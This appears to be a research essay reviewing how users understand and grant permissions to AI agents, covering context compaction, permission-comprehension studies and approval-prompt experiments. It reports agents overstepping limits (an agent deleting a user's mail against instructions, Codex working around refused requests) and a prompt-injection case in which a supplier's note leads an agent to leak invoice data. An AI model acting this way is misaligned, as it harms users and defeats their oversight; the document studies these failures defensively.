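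Yue saw all of that herself, but the cause is an inference. She said the real inbox was so large that it triggered context compaction, in which the software shortens or summarizes a long session's history so that the model can read it all at once, and that this removed her instruction. She also said that she had earlier removed every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's files, but might have missed something and hadn't figured that part out. The agent later admitted breaking her instruction, but that doesn't show whether it still had the instruction when it started deleting, since her complaints could have reminded it. The best evidence would be the compacted history.

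Her explanation is at least plausible. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) re-created the situation with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model. They gave the agent an inbox and nearly the same instruction, and let the software compact the history once it passed 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Then they sent a message that did not authorize any deletion, such as "continue". The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but it deleted mail after compaction in 30 of them.

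The instruction survived compaction in 25 of the sessions, and the agent deleted mail in two of those (8%). It deleted mail in 28 of the 75 sessions that lost the instruction (37%). Losing the instruction made deletion far more likely, but when the researchers repeated it right after compaction, the agent still deleted mail in 13 of the 100 sessions.

### What compaction drops

Users rarely see which parts of a conversation the model has lost. According to OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), ChatGPT truncates conversations that get too long, and users may not be aware of this or know which parts the model can still see. A user who scrolls up will often find their instruction where they typed it, so they have good reason to think it still applies.

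In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) studied 44 real coding sessions. They used one AI model to extract 269 constraints that users had stated before a compaction, and another to check which ones reached the next summary. The summaries kept 81% of the constraints overall, but dropped 36.8% of the instructions about what not to do or touch and 35.9% of those about how to work, compared with 6.2% of the requirements about what to build. This is probably because an agent can reread its files to see what it is building, whereas an instruction like "don't touch the billing folder" exists only in the conversation.

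An agent can also keep doing good work after its summaries have left out the user's limits. In another test, Salle and colleagues had agents rebuild existing programs under three rules against cheating, one of which banned internet access. The agents had instructions to keep the user's constraints, but on average the first summary left out 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65. For two of the models, the researchers found no link between the number of compactions and the quality of the work, so a user who judged a session by its results would not have noticed that the rules were missing. Claude Opus 4.6 left out about half a rule per summary, while GPT-5.3-Codex left out nearly all three. Both models have since been superseded, and newer ones may well write better summaries.

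Wang and colleagues report a much lower average survival rate for constraints, 17%. However, they inserted the constraints into very long histories, many stitched together from separate conversations, and mostly used small or open-weight models to write the summaries. The 81% from real sessions is therefore probably closer to what users of leading products get. Wording makes some difference. With one summarizer, labeling a constraint as important raised its chance of survival from 9% to 22%.

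Limits that only one user or company cares about seem most at risk. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) found that compaction raised the rate of rule-breaking across seven models from 0% to 30%. The increase was 8.3 times larger for an organization's own policies than for strict safety norms. A model has probably learned in training not to leak passwords, but it can learn only from the conversation that a particular office keeps its records until the manager has checked a list.

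### Informed trust or lapsed attention?

Users' habits also change with experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers Claude Code from late 2025 to early 2026, when the product still asked for approval by default. It measures turns, the stretches of work between when Claude starts and when it stops. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% are more relevant here. The cutoff for that group rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October and January, then fell somewhat. Long runs have probably become more common since, as Anthropic now promotes leaving Claude to work for hours.

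People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run without any manual approval in about 20% of their sessions, and people with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise as they gain experience, from checking each action beforehand to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. Other data fit this account of informed trust. Among Anthropic's own staff, success on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. In the study of 400,000 sessions, prompts from people with expert knowledge of the task led to 12 actions on average, compared with five for novices, and the experts' sessions succeeded more often. People who know a subject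 well seem able to delegate more work without losing control of the result.

But people can be experts in accounting without knowing what a Python rule permits. The same figures could also mean that people switched off prompts they had already stopped reading. In a later experiment by Anthropic, testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only 5% after 50 or more prompts.

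The rise in interruptions is weaker evidence of vigilance than it looks, because someone can watch closely for bad code and pay no attention to permissions. Users most often interrupted to supply technical context or corrections (32%), and next most often because Claude was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Anthropic's list of common reasons does not include objections to what Claude had access to, although some of the corrections may have been such objections.

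More ordinary explanations are also possible. Anthropic mentions that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more input, and that part of the shift may just be people moving away from a cautious default. People who reach 750 sessions may also have been more trusting from the start, because those who disliked the product had already left. Software is unusually easy to check, so the pattern may not hold for someone whose agent handles email or money.

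Researchers could distinguish informed trust from lapsed attention by looking at when users interrupt an agent and when they approve its actions automatically. If trust is informed, experienced users should interrupt more often when an agent leaves its scope than when it is merely slow, and should approve automatically more often in a folder with backups than in one without. To test this directly, researchers could insert a harmless but clearly out-of-scope action into the first hour of some sessions and the fifth hour of others. If attention lapses, fewer people should catch it in the fifth hour. They could also pause the session and ask the five questions of the working test, since a person may fail to stop an action either because they weren't looking or because they thought they had allowed it.

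### Six hours of invoices

Suppose the office manager starts more cautiously this time. At 9:00 she gives an agent one folder of invoices and bank statements. She asks it to match the invoices to the statements and list the records the company no longer needs, but not to delete anything until she has seen the list. The app correctly tells her that the agent can read that folder and write one spreadsheet, and that it will ask before doing anything else.

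| Time | What happens | What becomes possible | What she has in mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | The agent starts work | Reading one folder and writing a spreadsheet | The same |
| 9:40 | Some invoices are missing, so she connects the office mailbox | Reading all the office's mail | It will look for invoices |
| 10:30 | It asks to email a supplier, and she clicks "Always allow" | Emailing anyone without asking | It will write to that supplier |
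| 11:20 | The software compacts the history, and the summary omits her rule about deleting | No new action, but the rule no longer reaches the model | It will wait for her |
| 12:15 | It needs a program to match scans with payments, so she pre-approves Python | Changing or deleting any file her account can reach | It will match scans |
| 1:30 | It finds older records on another drive and starts a sub-agent to sort them | No new action, but a second agent has never seen the rule | Nothing; she is at lunch |
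| 3:00 | The list is ready | Deleting everything on it | She will read it first |

At 9:00 she could have correctly answered the questions about effects, limits and the worst plausible outcome, but by 3:00 she would get all of them wrong. She would say the worst outcome was a faulty spreadsheet, when the agent could delete the company's only copies of its records and write to every supplier. She might also be wrong about how to stop the agent, because ending the session could leave the mailbox connected and both standing permissions in place.

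She made only three decisions after the start, all reasonable, and none was about deleting. The agent may well show her the list and wait, as it did in most of Wang and colleagues' sessions without the instruction. But her records would then be safe because the model happened to wait, no longer because of anything she had told it.

### Ways to renew consent

One remedy is to let permissions expire, as the scope does under OpenAI's shutdown timer. If each of the manager's three permissions lasted an hour, she would have to renew them 11 times by 3:00: five times for the mailbox, four for email and twice for Python. The agent would stall during her lunch, and by the afternoon she would probably be renewing without reading. Permissions that expire when the task ends would not interrupt her that day, and each would require one prompt the next time she needed it. They would stop permissions from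 piling up between tasks, but would not prevent the growth within a single task, which caused all of her trouble here.

The agent could also pause at milestones to summarize what it has done, what it can now do and what it plans next. Three pauses in six hours seem bearable. Anthropic found that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see but only 3% of individual permission requests. This suggests that they think harder about plans, though a plan also gives them more to disagree with. If the agent keeps working while it waits for an answer, nobody loses time, but the manager may read about a step after it has happened. The software should compile the list of permissions and limits from its own records, because a model that has lost the rule about deleting can't include it in the summary.

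It is better to ask when the kind of effect changes, for example from reading to sending or from writing to deleting. That happened at 10:30 and 12:15, when the agent was already asking her something, so this rule would change the questions without adding any. At 12:15 the agent would tell her that pre-approving Python lets it delete files, and she could confine it to one folder instead. The rule would miss the step at 1:30, when the agent reached new files but the kind of effect stayed the same. Asking about new places too would add one interruption.

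Asking before every irreversible action would add few interruptions. In Anthropic's sample of nearly a million tool calls from its customers' agents, only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. At that rate, an agent that made 500 calls in six hours would ask about four times. The 0.8% figure relies on Claude's classification of each call. An agent that deletes files or sends mail all day would ask far more often.

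Zhang and colleagues provide some evidence that consulting the user helps agents stay within their authorization. Agents that consulted the user before finishing a task still exceeded their authorization in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for those that did not. The researchers did not assign agents to ask or not to ask, so the difference may partly reflect which tasks and models led to questions.

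Storing limits outside the conversation can preserve them without interrupting the user. Wang and colleagues had a small model read each of the user's messages, copy any constraint into a separate list, and attach the list to the compacted history. More than 90% of the constraints survived. In two-choice tests, the agent's model chose the action that respected the constraint 93–96% of the time, up from about 54% after ordinary compaction, barely better than guessing. Chen's version pins the rule so that compaction can't remove it. This brought violations back to 0% using about 47 tokens, although Chen also reports cases where it fails. An app could keep such a list on the screen to remind users of limits they have forgotten. The list would need updating when a user lifts a limit, or it would lead to needless questions.

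A stored sentence is still only text, so software also needs to enforce the most important limits. If Yue had connected her mail with permission only to read it, her limit would have held through any number of compactions. She would have been interrupted once, when she had gone through the suggestions and wanted the agent to carry them out.

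## How well do users understand what they have authorized?

The office manager in the invoice example is invented, so her mistakes show only what could go wrong. To learn how often real users make such mistakes, researchers have to ask them what their software can do and check their answers. They have done this for phone apps and headsets, but rarely for agents.

### Comprehension, preference and behavior

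Studies of permissions measure three different things. Comprehension is whether users can say what they have allowed, preference is what they would want to allow, and behavior is what they click. For the inbox assistant, researchers could test comprehension by asking users whether it can pay a bill without checking with them, and preference by asking whether they want it to. To measure behavior, they could record whether users left the payment card in the browser. Only comprehension shows directly whether the authorization was informed.

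People can have sensible preferences about permissions without knowing what those permissions cover. In the survey for *Let the Agent Do It?*, 58.9% of software practitioners said they would never give an agent access to email or other personal information. Someone who feels that way may still have connected a mailbox months ago and forgotten about it. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) found that people became less willing to grant permissions after an agent made a mistake, which is reasonable but doesn't require knowing what the permissions allow.

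Behavior can also be a misleading sign of understanding. Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012) interviewed 25 phone owners for *Android Permissions*, and five could describe a time when they had refused to install an app because of its permissions. Two of those five did very poorly when asked what permissions meant, and one couldn't explain a single permission correctly. Approvals are just as ambiguous. Yan (2026) found in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* that people who wrote their own rules mostly chose "ask", and then approved two-thirds of the out-of-scope actions they were asked about. They may have misread those actions, or they may have understood them and wanted what was offered, such as a $12 travel insurance policy.

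### What programmers can see

*Let the Agent Do It?* draws on interviews with 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and a later survey of 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Fourteen of the interviewees used AI assistants every day.

These practitioners understood agents mainly through what they could see, such as changed files, logs and displayed reasoning. One interviewee said, "I only understand the output of what it's giving me". Another knew the basic principles of machine learning but not what the code editor was doing out of sight. In the survey, 73.9% reviewed an agent's changes by hand and 67.0% checked its reasoning or logs. Most of this checking happens during or after the work, so it probably informs the next permission more than the current one. It also misses whatever the product doesn't display. An interviewee who worked with sub-agents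 said of the sub-agents' actions and instructions, "you can't really perceive that".

The interviews include several beliefs that turned out to be wrong:

- One person gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project. It changed other projects too.
- Another gave an agent full permission and later found extra files and an edited README, the file that introduces a project to its readers.
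- A third approved an action expecting one thing, and the agent did something else.
- The same person refused several requests from Codex while fixing a bug. Codex stopped asking and carried on by another route, and the user couldn't tell whether the new route respected the refusals.

In the first two cases, people seem to have expected their request to limit the agent, but only the settings did. In the last, the user thought that saying no had ruled out a whole approach, but it may have ruled out only one action. The researchers did not check these recollections against logs, so some of the agents may have behaved better than their users remember. The users' beliefs are still informative, because each user found out about the gap only after the agent had acted.

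The survey respondents were far more confident than the interviewees. Of the 115, 73.0% said they fully understood how their agents behaved and 0.9% said they didn't understand at all, whereas almost half of the interviewees described their understanding as partial or absent. The researchers warn that people usually rate their own understanding too highly. There is a hint of this in the survey itself, since 62.6% also doubted that agents were really doing what they claimed. About 84 people claimed full understanding and 72 had doubts, so at least

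84 + 72 − 115 = 41

people must have said both. They need not have contradicted themselves, because someone can know what an agent is allowed to do and still distrust its reports. But "full understanding" can't have meant that they always knew what it was doing.

### An email that went out too soon

In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) gave 20 computer science undergraduates at Virginia Tech five everyday tasks to do with OpenClaw. All had used ChatGPT, but none had used OpenClaw or a comparable agent. The tasks used fake documents and a test email account. After each task, the students rated several things from 1 to 5. The table gives the averages.

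| Task | Success | Understood beforehand what it would do | Trust | Wanted it to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a tuition deadline | 4.80 | 4.00 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.20 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.50 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan two days of work | 4.30 | 3.75 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check an assignment before submission | 4.80 | 3.70 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

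OpenClaw sent the email without showing it to the students first. When the researchers asked what had been most confusing or risky about the task, all 20 mentioned this, and 18 wanted a preview. The students were much calmer about the assignment check, although the researchers had designed it as the task with the highest stakes. In that task, the agent only named the file to submit, and the students could look at it before doing anything.

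Pochampally and colleagues use "delegation regret" to mean the feeling that an agent did a decent job but should not have acted without permission. They conclude that the students' regret came from the agent exceeding its perceived authority rather than from errors. The comments support this, since most students thought the email was adequate or good. But errors may have contributed a little, because the email had the lowest success rating of the five tasks.

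It is less clear whether the agent exceeded its actual authority. The task was to draft *and send* an email. One student admitted telling OpenClaw to send it, but still thought a guardrail should have held the message for review. By Zhang and colleagues' definition of overreach, an agent that sends an email on request has stayed within its instruction. The students knew that OpenClaw could send email but misunderstood its limits, expecting it to stop before sending when that version had no such stop.

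In the planning task, OpenClaw saved the schedule as a file as well as displaying it, which eight of the 20 students hadn't expected. Before the sessions, 15 of the 20 had listed security and unintended actions among their main concerns. General worry about agents apparently didn't help students predict that asking for a schedule would create a file.

The students rated their own understanding, so the study did not test comprehension, and their ratings didn't differ reliably between tasks. Everyone did the tasks in the same order with the same agent, and an agent that showed a draft first might have caused little regret. All 20 students agreed about the email, which is striking for so small a group, but the question invited them to name something risky.

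### Questions about an agent's reach

Some users are unsure about much more basic matters. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) examined real conversations between programmers and chat assistants and found signs of uncertainty about whether the assistant could open web pages, run code, remember earlier sessions or reach the user's own computer. The researchers inferred this from what people typed, and someone who pastes in a link may just be testing whether the assistant can open it. The confusion is understandable because two products built on the same model can differ on all of these points.

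Posts by OpenClaw users are more encouraging. According to *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (2026), these users described risk in terms of the files, credentials and networks the agent could reach, rather than harm they had suffered. One wanted to know "whether it can touch anything outside the workspace indirectly", which a list of tools doesn't show. Another ran OpenClaw on a rented server so that it couldn't reach their files. People who write about their agent's configuration online are probably much better informed than most users, but their posts show that users can learn to think about an agent's action space.

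Users who want to learn more may find little to read. Wen (2026), in *Toward User Comprehension Supports for LLM Agent Skill Specifications*, used an automated phrase search to check the descriptions of 878 cybersecurity "skills", files of instructions that an agent loads to do a particular kind of job. Only 51.4% showed signs of stating the skill's limits, and 19.0% included an example. Just 2.3% covered all four things Wen expected to help readers: what the skill needs, what it produces, where it stops working and an example. Wen points out that only a study with users could show whether such text gives people accurate expectations.

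### Tests on phones and headsets

In 2011, Felt and colleagues directly tested how well people understood app permissions on Android phones. At the time, Android listed an app's permissions before installing it, and the user could accept them all or cancel. The researchers surveyed 308 Android users and interviewed 25. About 17% of each group paid attention to the permissions when they installed an app.

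In the survey's quiz, each person saw three permissions and chose what each one allowed. An answer counted as right only if it included every correct option and no wrong ones. Of the 302 people who answered all three questions, eight (3%) got them all right. Only 21% of answers were right, but 53% included at least one correct option. Many people therefore had a rough idea of what a permission allowed but were wrong about how far it went.

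Headings caused some of the errors. The permission to dial phone numbers appeared under the heading "Services that cost you money", and almost as many people thought it let an app charge their credit card (32%) as thought it let the app place calls (35%).

In the interviews, the researchers gave users a task close to predicting an agent's actions. They asked each person to look at the permissions of an app already on their phone and say whether it could send text messages without their knowledge. Nine of the 25 answered correctly, no better than guessing. Four people had picked an app that could send texts, and three of them said it couldn't. Of the 21 whose app couldn't, 11 said it could. One woman correctly repeated the researchers' explanation of the texting permission just after hearing it, but still answered incorrectly. A man with some Android programming experience also got it wrong.

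Felt and colleagues concluded that people can't reason about permissions that are absent. A user who sees "full Internet access" can't be sure that it excludes text messages unless they know that Android has a separate permission for texting. Android had 134 permissions at the time, so hardly anyone could have known them all.

Android later began asking for permissions while people used an app, but apps built for older versions still received every permission at installation. Shen, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Can Systems Explain Permissions Better?*, showed 180 Android users the notice for such an app, and 38.3% wrongly believed that the app would ask again later. The mistake mattered because 61.8% of the 4,636 phones in another part of the study had at least one of these apps. In the survey, 80.0% of people knew they could withdraw a permission afterwards, but only one of the roughly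 2,900 phone owners who had an older app had done so.

Shen and colleagues also asked 359 Android and iPhone users what various permissions allowed, and 6.1% got the scope right. Among Android users, 34.4% chose only correct options but missed some, as did 21.2% of iPhone users. More than 60% on each system included something the permission didn't allow. For example, 37.3% thought that permission to use the camera also let an app see existing photos. Users also missed things that permissions did allow. Only 23.5% knew that permission to make phone calls also revealed the phone's unique ID.

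More recently, Cheng, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *User Comprehension and Comfort with Eye-Tracking and Hand-Tracking Permissions in Augmented Reality*, tested 280 people who had never used the Microsoft, Meta or Apple headsets in the study. Each person saw screenshots from one headset and marked statements about it as true, false or "I don't know". They got about 43% right overall. They did better on what the tracking could do for them (53% for eye tracking and 58% for hand tracking) than on privacy (32% and 30%). Apple's headset gives apps no eye-tracking data, but 72.9% of the people who saw its screenshots thought an app could recognize them by their iris.

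People who felt better informed about a headset also felt more comfortable using it, with correlations of about 0.6. Cheng and colleagues note that permission screens may make people comfortable whether or not they understand them. This is a reason for caution about the self-reports of the 73.0% of practitioners who said they fully understood their agents. However, screenshots are a poor substitute for wearing a headset, and someone who had used one for a week might do better.

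### What carries over to agents

The finding that seems to apply best to agents is that people often expect another chance to say no after they grant permission. Many Android users expected older apps to ask again, and the students expected to see the email before it was sent. People who expect this have less reason to think hard about the first permission. The mistake is even easier to make with agents, because the same agent may ask before one action, let another model review the next, and take a third without any check.

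The difficulty with absent permissions should also carry over to AI agents. A user who sees "mail, calendar, web browser" has to infer that the assistant can't erase messages immediately. The user in the first section's example worried that it could, the same kind of error that 11 phone owners made about text messages.

In a list of an agent's effects, a row labeled "Spend" could mislead people just as Android's heading "Services that cost you money" did. An entry such as "Pay with the card saved in the browser" is safer because it specifies which money the agent can use and how.

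The percentages themselves don't carry over to agents. Android has replaced the screens that Felt and colleagues tested, and a phone permission had a fixed meaning that researchers could look up. An agent's action space has no such fixed meaning, so users have more to misunderstand. But unlike phone owners, users of agents can watch the agent work and ask it in plain language whether it can send a text message, though its answer may be wrong. I expect the extra complexity to outweigh this help, but no study has compared the two.

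### A test of whether users can predict an agent's actions

None of these studies of agents compared what users believed their agent could do with a checked list of what it could do. The two that questioned people directly relied on programmers and computer science students, who probably understand more about software than ordinary users do. Ordinary users may not understand their own agents less well, though, because programmers often give agents a command line, whose effects are harder to predict than those of a mail connection.

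A direct test of comprehension would not be expensive. Its materials could be modeled on Yan's experiment, in which 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated day of 18 agent actions, each described in plain language. The test would ask participants what the agent *could* do, whereas Yan asked what they would approve.

Participants could set up the inbox assistant with a test account. One group would see the names of its tools, another would see the table of effects and limits, and a third would see neither. The information should appear as an ordinary step in the setup, with no hint that questions will follow, because people who expect a quiz read more carefully than people who want their inbox sorted. Everyone would then get the same 20 actions in random order, ten that the assistant could take and ten that it couldn't. For each one they would choose "without asking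 me", "only after asking me" or "not at all". Some of the items might be:

| Action | Correct answer |
|---|---|
| Move every email from your bank to the trash | Without asking |
| Buy a plane ticket | Without asking |
| Copy a sentence from an email into a form on a website | Without asking |
| Send an email to your boss | Only after asking |
| Erase an email at once, skipping the trash | Not at all |
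| Delete an event from your calendar | Not at all |

Finding ten actions that the assistant can't take would be harder than it sounds. Even "make a phone call" might not qualify, because an assistant with a browser and a payment card could hire an online service to make the call. The researchers should therefore try all 20 actions before the study instead of trusting the tools' descriptions.

The results should keep two kinds of error apart. A miss is an action that the assistant could take and the participant thinks it couldn't. A false alarm is an action that it couldn't take and the participant thinks it could. Suppose Ana recognizes four of the ten possible actions and has no false alarms, while Ben recognizes all ten but also believes in six impossible ones. Both get 14 of the 20 right. They also tie on a common measure that subtracts the rate of false alarms from the rate of correct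 recognition:

Ana: 4/10 − 0/10 = 0.4

Ben: 10/10 − 6/10 = 0.4

This measure is useful because guessing scores about zero on average, as does answering that the agent can do everything. The phone owners in the texting question would score 1/4 − 11/21, or about −0.27, although four apps that could send texts are too few to distinguish that score from guessing. But the measure doesn't show the difference between Ana and Ben. Ana may have authorized payments without knowing it, while Ben knows about the payments but may turn down a helpful product or spend an afternoon backing up mail that was never in danger. For informed authorization, Ana's errors are usually worse, especially if the actions she missed are expensive or permanent.

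The researchers should also count how often people wrongly expect the assistant to ask before acting. Someone who makes that mistake about the plane ticket has recognized that the assistant can buy one, so the error wouldn't count as a miss.

A list of 20 actions unavoidably suggests some that participants hadn't considered. A user who had never thought about payments may tick "buy a plane ticket" as soon as they see it. So before showing the list, the researchers should ask participants to write down what the assistant might do that they would mind. This open question would also cover more of the five-part test of informed authorization, such as the worst plausible outcome, which a checklist can't capture well.

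About 300 people would be enough for a first version. If participants' miss rates varied with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, a study with 100 people in each group would have about an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of eight points between two groups. The researchers could question the same people again a week later, after the assistant had gained a new permission, to see whether their answers reflected the change.

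The table of effects would have been useful if it reduced misses without adding false alarms. If misses fell and false alarms rose by the same amount, the table would have made people more suspicious of the assistant without improving their understanding of what it can do.

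## Which ways of asking for permission lead to better decisions?

People can know exactly what an agent can do and still click "allow" without reading. So researchers need to test users' decisions as well as their understanding, by measuring how often people stop actions they should stop and how much time and useful work they lose in the process. Several experiments from 2026 did this, mostly with approval prompts. Of 21 agent products, 15 used such prompts in April 2026, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026).

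### A trial with 1,053 testers

Anthropic published the largest of these experiments in August 2026, when it announced that auto mode would become Claude Code's default for most individual and team subscribers. Through a research vendor, it paid 1,053 testers to do coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the experiment replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed.

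The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%). Auto mode, in which a second AI model reviews each action, blocked 937 of them (89%). It blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved and allowed six that a tester had refused. The other two numbers in the table are calculated from the totals.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

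If every command had needed approval from both the tester and auto mode, 110 would still have gone through, compared with 116 for auto mode alone. So someone who reviews prompts the way these testers did adds almost nothing to the automated check.

The testers had less to lose than most users, since they weren't working on their own code. But people who know they are being evaluated may take more care than usual. Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result, and it doesn't report how many harmless commands auto mode would have blocked in the trial. That number matters because a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Auto mode doesn't block everything in practice, since only about 10% of sessions at Gusto, an Anthropic customer, included a block.

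Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded how much harm the agent did and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Severe harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This agrees with the trial but is weaker evidence, because users chose their own mode, and those who approve by hand may do so because their work is riskier.

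Willison accepts that automated review is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps. But he points out that it still misses 11% of dangerous commands, and he wants more independent confirmation that it can withstand hidden instructions. He worries, for example, that a software package could contain instructions for the agent to run a routine-looking download that steals the user's data.

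### Why the catch rate matters more than the approval rate

Anthropic found that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, and argues that such a high rate suggests many users click reflexively. But Anthropic acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, which careful users would approve too, so the approval rate can't show whether users are clicking reflexively.

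Nearly all permission requests are harmless, so the approval rate mostly reflects how people treat harmless requests. Suppose Mia and Tom each see 1,000 requests, five of them dangerous. Mia reads them all and refuses the five dangerous ones, plus 25 harmless ones she doesn't want. Tom refuses 30 at random. Both approve 97%, but Mia stops all five dangerous requests, while Tom most likely stops none.

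The catch rate, which is the share of dangerous commands that a person stops, does distinguish Mia from Tom. At 13.6%, each dangerous command has an 86.4% chance of passing. If catches are independent, the chance that three dangerous commands all pass is

0.864 × 0.864 × 0.864 ≈ 0.64

or about 64%. But a single command can be enough to do serious damage, and the chance that at least one of the three passes is 1 − 0.136³, or 99.7%. With auto mode's catch rate of 89%, all three would pass about 0.1% of the time and at least one would pass about 30% of the time. Auto mode is far safer than the testers were, but it isn't safe enough to be the only protection for something irreplaceable.

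A user who misses one dangerous command may be more likely to miss another. If 13.6% of people read every prompt carefully and everyone else reads none, 86% of users would let all three commands through. The trial can't show whether misses are related in this way, because each tester saw only one dangerous command. An automated check may likewise miss the same kind of command every time.

### Habituation

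Habituation is the decline in people's attention to a repeated prompt. In Anthropic's trial, the testers' catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's catch rate stayed flat, which suggests that the later commands weren't harder to recognize. Habituation is therefore a likely explanation, but testers who reached 50 prompts may also have clicked faster from the start or been tired from hours of coding.

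*Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that users may repeatedly approve requests out of habit, fatigue or pressure to get work done, rather than because they trust the agent more. Software that learns from users' clicks could therefore treat fatigue as a preference.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the agent acted without a prompt, and some users had turned prompts off to avoid answering hundreds of them per session. In 31, a prompt appeared but didn't give the user enough information. (Some reports involved both problems.) These reports show how prompts fail, but they can't be used to estimate how often, because they leave out the times when a prompt worked.

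Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two ways users could avoid permission prompts before auto mode existed. A sandbox is safe, but users have to configure it for each new capability. Skipping all permission checks takes no effort but is unsafe in most situations.

### What a prompt shows

Even an attentive user can't make a good decision if the prompt leaves out important information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* gives the example of a routine-looking request to run `python3 setup.py`. Approving it allows any code in the script to run.

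*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested whether better permission prompts help. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the individual invoice lines into a file. The agent then asks to send `report.csv` to the auditor. The user has approved the auditor as a recipient and the file name looks normal, so the user can't tell from the request that sending the file would break their rule.

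Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe. Twenty people saw each of four screens:

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Comprehension | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| Also the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
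| The same facts, with the consequence in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

For the invoices, people read in the consequence statement that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows and would send it to the auditor. This wasn't labeled a violation, so they still had to compare it with the limit they had set.

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The consequence statement seems to have helped further, but the evidence is weak. After adjustment, the approval rate for unsafe requests was 7.9 percentage points lower with the statement than with the log, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. People also decided about five seconds faster with the statement. It didn't help when the violation depended on a chain of several steps; people approved 7 of 30 of those unsafe requests with each screen.

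Even with the short description, people in this experiment stopped 45% of unsafe requests, compared with 13.6% in Anthropic's trial. The tasks and participants differed, but a likely reason is that half of the requests here were unsafe. People who often see unsafe requests have a reason to keep reading, whereas a Claude Code user may approve hundreds of harmless commands before a dangerous one appears. The better screens might therefore be much less effective in daily use.

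Detailed prompts also take time to read, so they are only practical if there are few of them. At 33 seconds each, 100 prompts would take 55 minutes. An agent that asked only before irreversible actions might ask about four times in six hours, at the rate Anthropic found among its customers, and reading those prompts would take just over two minutes.

The consequence statement also has to be accurate. Hossain and colleagues built software that traces where files come from, and it detected 89.2% of 120 violations. When it misses a violation, the screen could reassure a user who might have been suspicious of a plain prompt. *Let the Agent Do It?* proposes the simpler addition of showing whether the user could recover from the action, which would answer the fourth question of the working test.

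### Rules set before the work starts

Users could avoid most prompts by deciding once, in advance. Yan tested this in August 2026 with 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, including sorting an inbox, getting to the airport and finishing the plans for a trip. Eleven actions were necessary for the tasks the user had assigned, such as booking a $35 ride. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading the user's private messages. Everyone saw the same plain-language description of each action, but they used one of three permission systems:

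- **A prompt for every action.** Thirty-four people allowed or denied all 18.
- **An assistant that decides when to ask.** For 44 people, a model had sorted the actions beforehand. It let eight through and referred ten to the user, including all seven cases of overreach.
- **Standing rules.** Thirty-five people first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and accessing private information. Five actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

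| | Prompt for every action | Assistant decides when to ask | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Total time, including setting rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

People who wrote their own rules blocked the least overreach. After adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less than people who saw every prompt (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than people whose assistant decided when to ask, but that difference was not reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. The rules cut prompts by about 40% but didn't reliably save time, because people needed time to set them. Necessary actions mostly went ahead in all three groups.

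The rules protected people poorly because most of them, 114 of 140, told the assistant to ask. For private information, a "never" rule would have blocked only overreach, but 23 of the 35 people chose "ask". They couldn't have known this when they set the rule, so "ask" was a reasonable choice. But when the assistant asked about overreach, people who had set rules approved it 66.8% of the time, compared with 40.3% for people who saw every prompt. If they had approved it at the lower rate, they would have blocked about 61% of overreach, roughly the same as the people who saw every prompt.

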